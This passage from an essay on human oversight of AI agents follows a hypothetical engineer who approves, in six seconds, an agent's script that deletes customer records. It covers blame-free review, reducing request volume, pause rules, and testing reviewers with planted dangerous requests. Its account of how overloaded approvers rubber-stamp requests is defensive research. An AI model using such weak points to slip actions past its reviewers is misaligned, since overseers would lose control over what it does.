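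Suppose the engineer's company expects them to spend two hours a day reviewing the agent's requests. One day the agent makes 240, which leaves 30 seconds for each. The engineer approves request 171, a cleanup script, after six seconds. The script deletes 40,000 customer records, and the company restores all but the last day's changes from a backup.

The company should first stop the agent and then save everything that might explain the approval, including the script, the agent's instructions and permissions, the model version, and the other requests in the queue. Investigators also need the screen exactly as the engineer saw it, not just a log entry marked "approved", because at Three Mile Island what the operators saw on their instruments explained much of what they did. The engineer should describe the events in their own words within a day, before reading anyone else's analysis.

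Case histories are the main support for this step. Anthropic could revise its explanation in September because it had kept the transcripts. It had searched about 141,000 of them before its July report, and it found the fourth incident only after noticing that this search had missed some transcripts. Article 73 similarly protects evidence by requiring providers to tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later inquiry.

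Preserving the record could keep the agent offline for several hours, and the saved data may include customers' private information. A complete record also makes the engineer easier to blame, just as records of overridden alerts make doctors easier to blame. The company can reduce this risk by recording the engineer's working conditions as carefully as the approval, and by deciding in advance who may read the engineer's account.

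### Checking time, information and authority

The reviewers should next ask whether the engineer could have prevented the harm. Reading a script properly takes about four minutes in this example, so reading all 240 would have taken 16 hours. The engineer had to skim, and nothing on the screen showed that this script needed more attention than the others. The engineer could refuse requests, but a dashboard showed managers how long each overseer kept the agent waiting, so careful reading looked like poor performance.

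These questions follow from Sterz and colleagues' conditions for responsibility, which rest on philosophical argument. Beckers and colleagues' experiment gives another reason to ask them explicitly, because the onlookers in it made little allowance for drivers being unable to take over.

People who know that the script caused damage will find it hard to judge the engineer's approval fairly. The company could hide the same request among routine ones in a test environment and give them to ten colleagues who haven't heard which script caused the damage. If eight approve the request, the engineer's decision was clearly not unusual, though the true share of colleagues who would approve it could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If none do, the incident's reviewers have reason to look more closely at what the engineer was doing.

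This would take perhaps an hour of each colleague's time. It works badly if everyone is already on guard after the incident, because too many people will refuse and the engineer will look careless. Eight approvals would clear the engineer but would be a reason to worry about the whole team.

### Separating learning from discipline

The company should separate the review of causes from any decision about punishment. Someone with no influence over the engineer's pay or promotion should run the review. If there are signs of recklessness, a separate panel that includes people who do the same job should decide on discipline, using only evidence from outside the engineer's account. The FAA accepted a similar limit when it promised to punish reckless pilots only on evidence from outside their reports.

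In this case, the agent's log shows that the engineer had approved the previous sixty cleanup scripts just as quickly, and all of them were harmless. This habit is risky and calls for coaching rather than discipline. If the log showed that the engineer had opened a warning about live records and clicked past it, the panel would have to decide whether discipline was warranted.

The best support for separating incident reporting from punishment comes from aviation, where people reported far more to NASA than they had to the FAA, which could punish them. But that evidence doesn't show whether oversight improved, and nobody has tested the arrangement with people who supervise AI.

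Running two processes is slow, and in a company of twelve people the same manager may have to run both, though an outside reviewer could help. Keeping the processes separate may also let a careless person escape punishment if the only proof is their own account. Some managers will find that intolerable after a serious loss, but if they used the account to punish the person, everyone else would disclose less after the next incident.

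The company also shouldn't promise more confidentiality than it can deliver, because a court or regulator may be able to demand the review's notes. It would be better to tell the engineer beforehand who might obtain them. Early explanations can change, so the company should delay any permanent sanction until the inquiry is finished. If safety is an immediate concern, it can move the engineer to other work on full pay, though colleagues may still see this as punishment.

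### Fixing the system without adding rubber stamps

The most reliable fix is to make the harmful action impossible or reversible. The company could stop the agent from deleting live records, or keep deleted records recoverable for a month. It could also run each script on a copy of the database and show the reviewer how many records it would delete. The first two measures protect customers even when the reviewer is tired, and the third gives the reviewer better information.

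Evidence for such changes comes from experiments and cases in other fields. Faas and colleagues' drone study gives some support to removing dangerous options, but the version that helped also made people feel less responsible, which is a drawback if they still have to notice other dangers. Restrictions also take time to build and make the agent less useful to people who have good reasons to delete things.

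After an incident, managers may prefer to add a second approval because it is quick to set up and looks strict. Suppose the engineer catches 30% of dangerous requests and a second reviewer would independently catch 30% of the rest, for a total of 51%. But the second reviewer may assume that the engineer has already read the script, and the engineer may relax because someone else will check. If their rates fall to 20% and 10%, together they catch 28%, slightly less than the engineer caught alone, and the review takes twice as much staff time.

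These figures are invented, and a second reviewer with different expertise could be valuable. But each extra approval gives someone another request to review, and in Anthropic's earlier test of permission requests, people were less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a long session. Two approvers can also blame each other when something goes wrong, which weakens any caution that accountability had produced.

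The company could make better use of the same two hours by sending the engineer fewer requests. If letting the agent rename files and run tests without asking removes 200 of the 240 requests, the engineer has three minutes for each of the remaining 40. But nobody will notice if an automatically approved action turns out to be dangerous, so someone has to keep checking the list of those actions.

Making a pause the default in doubtful cases may also help. After its incident, OpenAI introduced a rule that staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who has the right to make such decisions. In the earlier model, the rule reduces the blame for a needless pause, because a responder who stops a harmless test has followed the company's rule, and this should lower the override threshold.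 The rule might have changed the decision of 27 June more than a faster alert would have, since staff did receive an alert that day and let the test continue.

The rule is weakest where it relies on staff to judge that an alert is false. If most alerts are false and every pause delays a release, staff will feel pressure to dismiss alerts within the half hour. OpenAI would need to check a sample of dismissed alerts to find out whether staff were dismissing real ones.

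### Testing later oversight with planted errors

To find out whether its response made oversight better or worse, the company can plant dangerous requests among the agent's real ones, count how many the reviewers refuse, and block any that they approve from running. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

It also needs to know how often reviewers refuse harmless requests. The table shows invented results for a team that sees 100 planted requests in each period.

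| Period | Planted requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 60 of 100 | 5% | 1.9 |
| After a reprimand, with nothing else changed | 72 of 100 | 12% | 1.8 |
| After the screen shows what a script will delete | 80 of 100 | 5% | 2.5 |

The reprimand made the team more likely to refuse everything, but no better at recognising danger. A manager who looked only at the first column of results would wrongly conclude that it had worked. The new screen improved the team's judgement.

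AI developers already run tests like this on software. Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents and checked whether its monitors would have caught them, and OpenAI plans automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. Anthropic's earlier test shows that developers can also plant requests for human reviewers.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 60% to 40%, a company needs about 97 planted requests before the incident and 97 after. An engineer who reviews 240 requests a day, 1% of them planted, takes about eight weeks to see 97. A team of ten takes less than a week, so the method suits teams better than individuals. The company has to start planting requests before an incident to have a baseline. To isolate the effect of a reprimand, it also needs a comparable team that didn't receive one.

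Planted requests take up reviewers' time and can do real damage if the safeguard meant to block them fails. They also make dangerous requests more common than usual. Reviewers who know that one request in a hundred is a plant will probably look more carefully than they would if they faced only real dangers, at one in ten thousand, so the results will overstate how many real errors they catch. The extra care is useful unless reviewers learn to recognise the plants and relax about everything else.

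The tests could also become another source of blame. An engineer who loses a bonus for missing a plant has the same reason to refuse everything as one reprimanded after a real incident. So the company should announce the tests in advance, report results only for whole teams and keep them out of performance reviews. Managers will be tempted to break this rule when one person keeps missing plants. A reasonable exception would be to offer that person training or different work, as long as the company says so before the tests begin.

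Finally, the company can count how many of the refused planted requests the reviewers report. This shows whether the people who maintain the agent are likely to hear about similar real requests.
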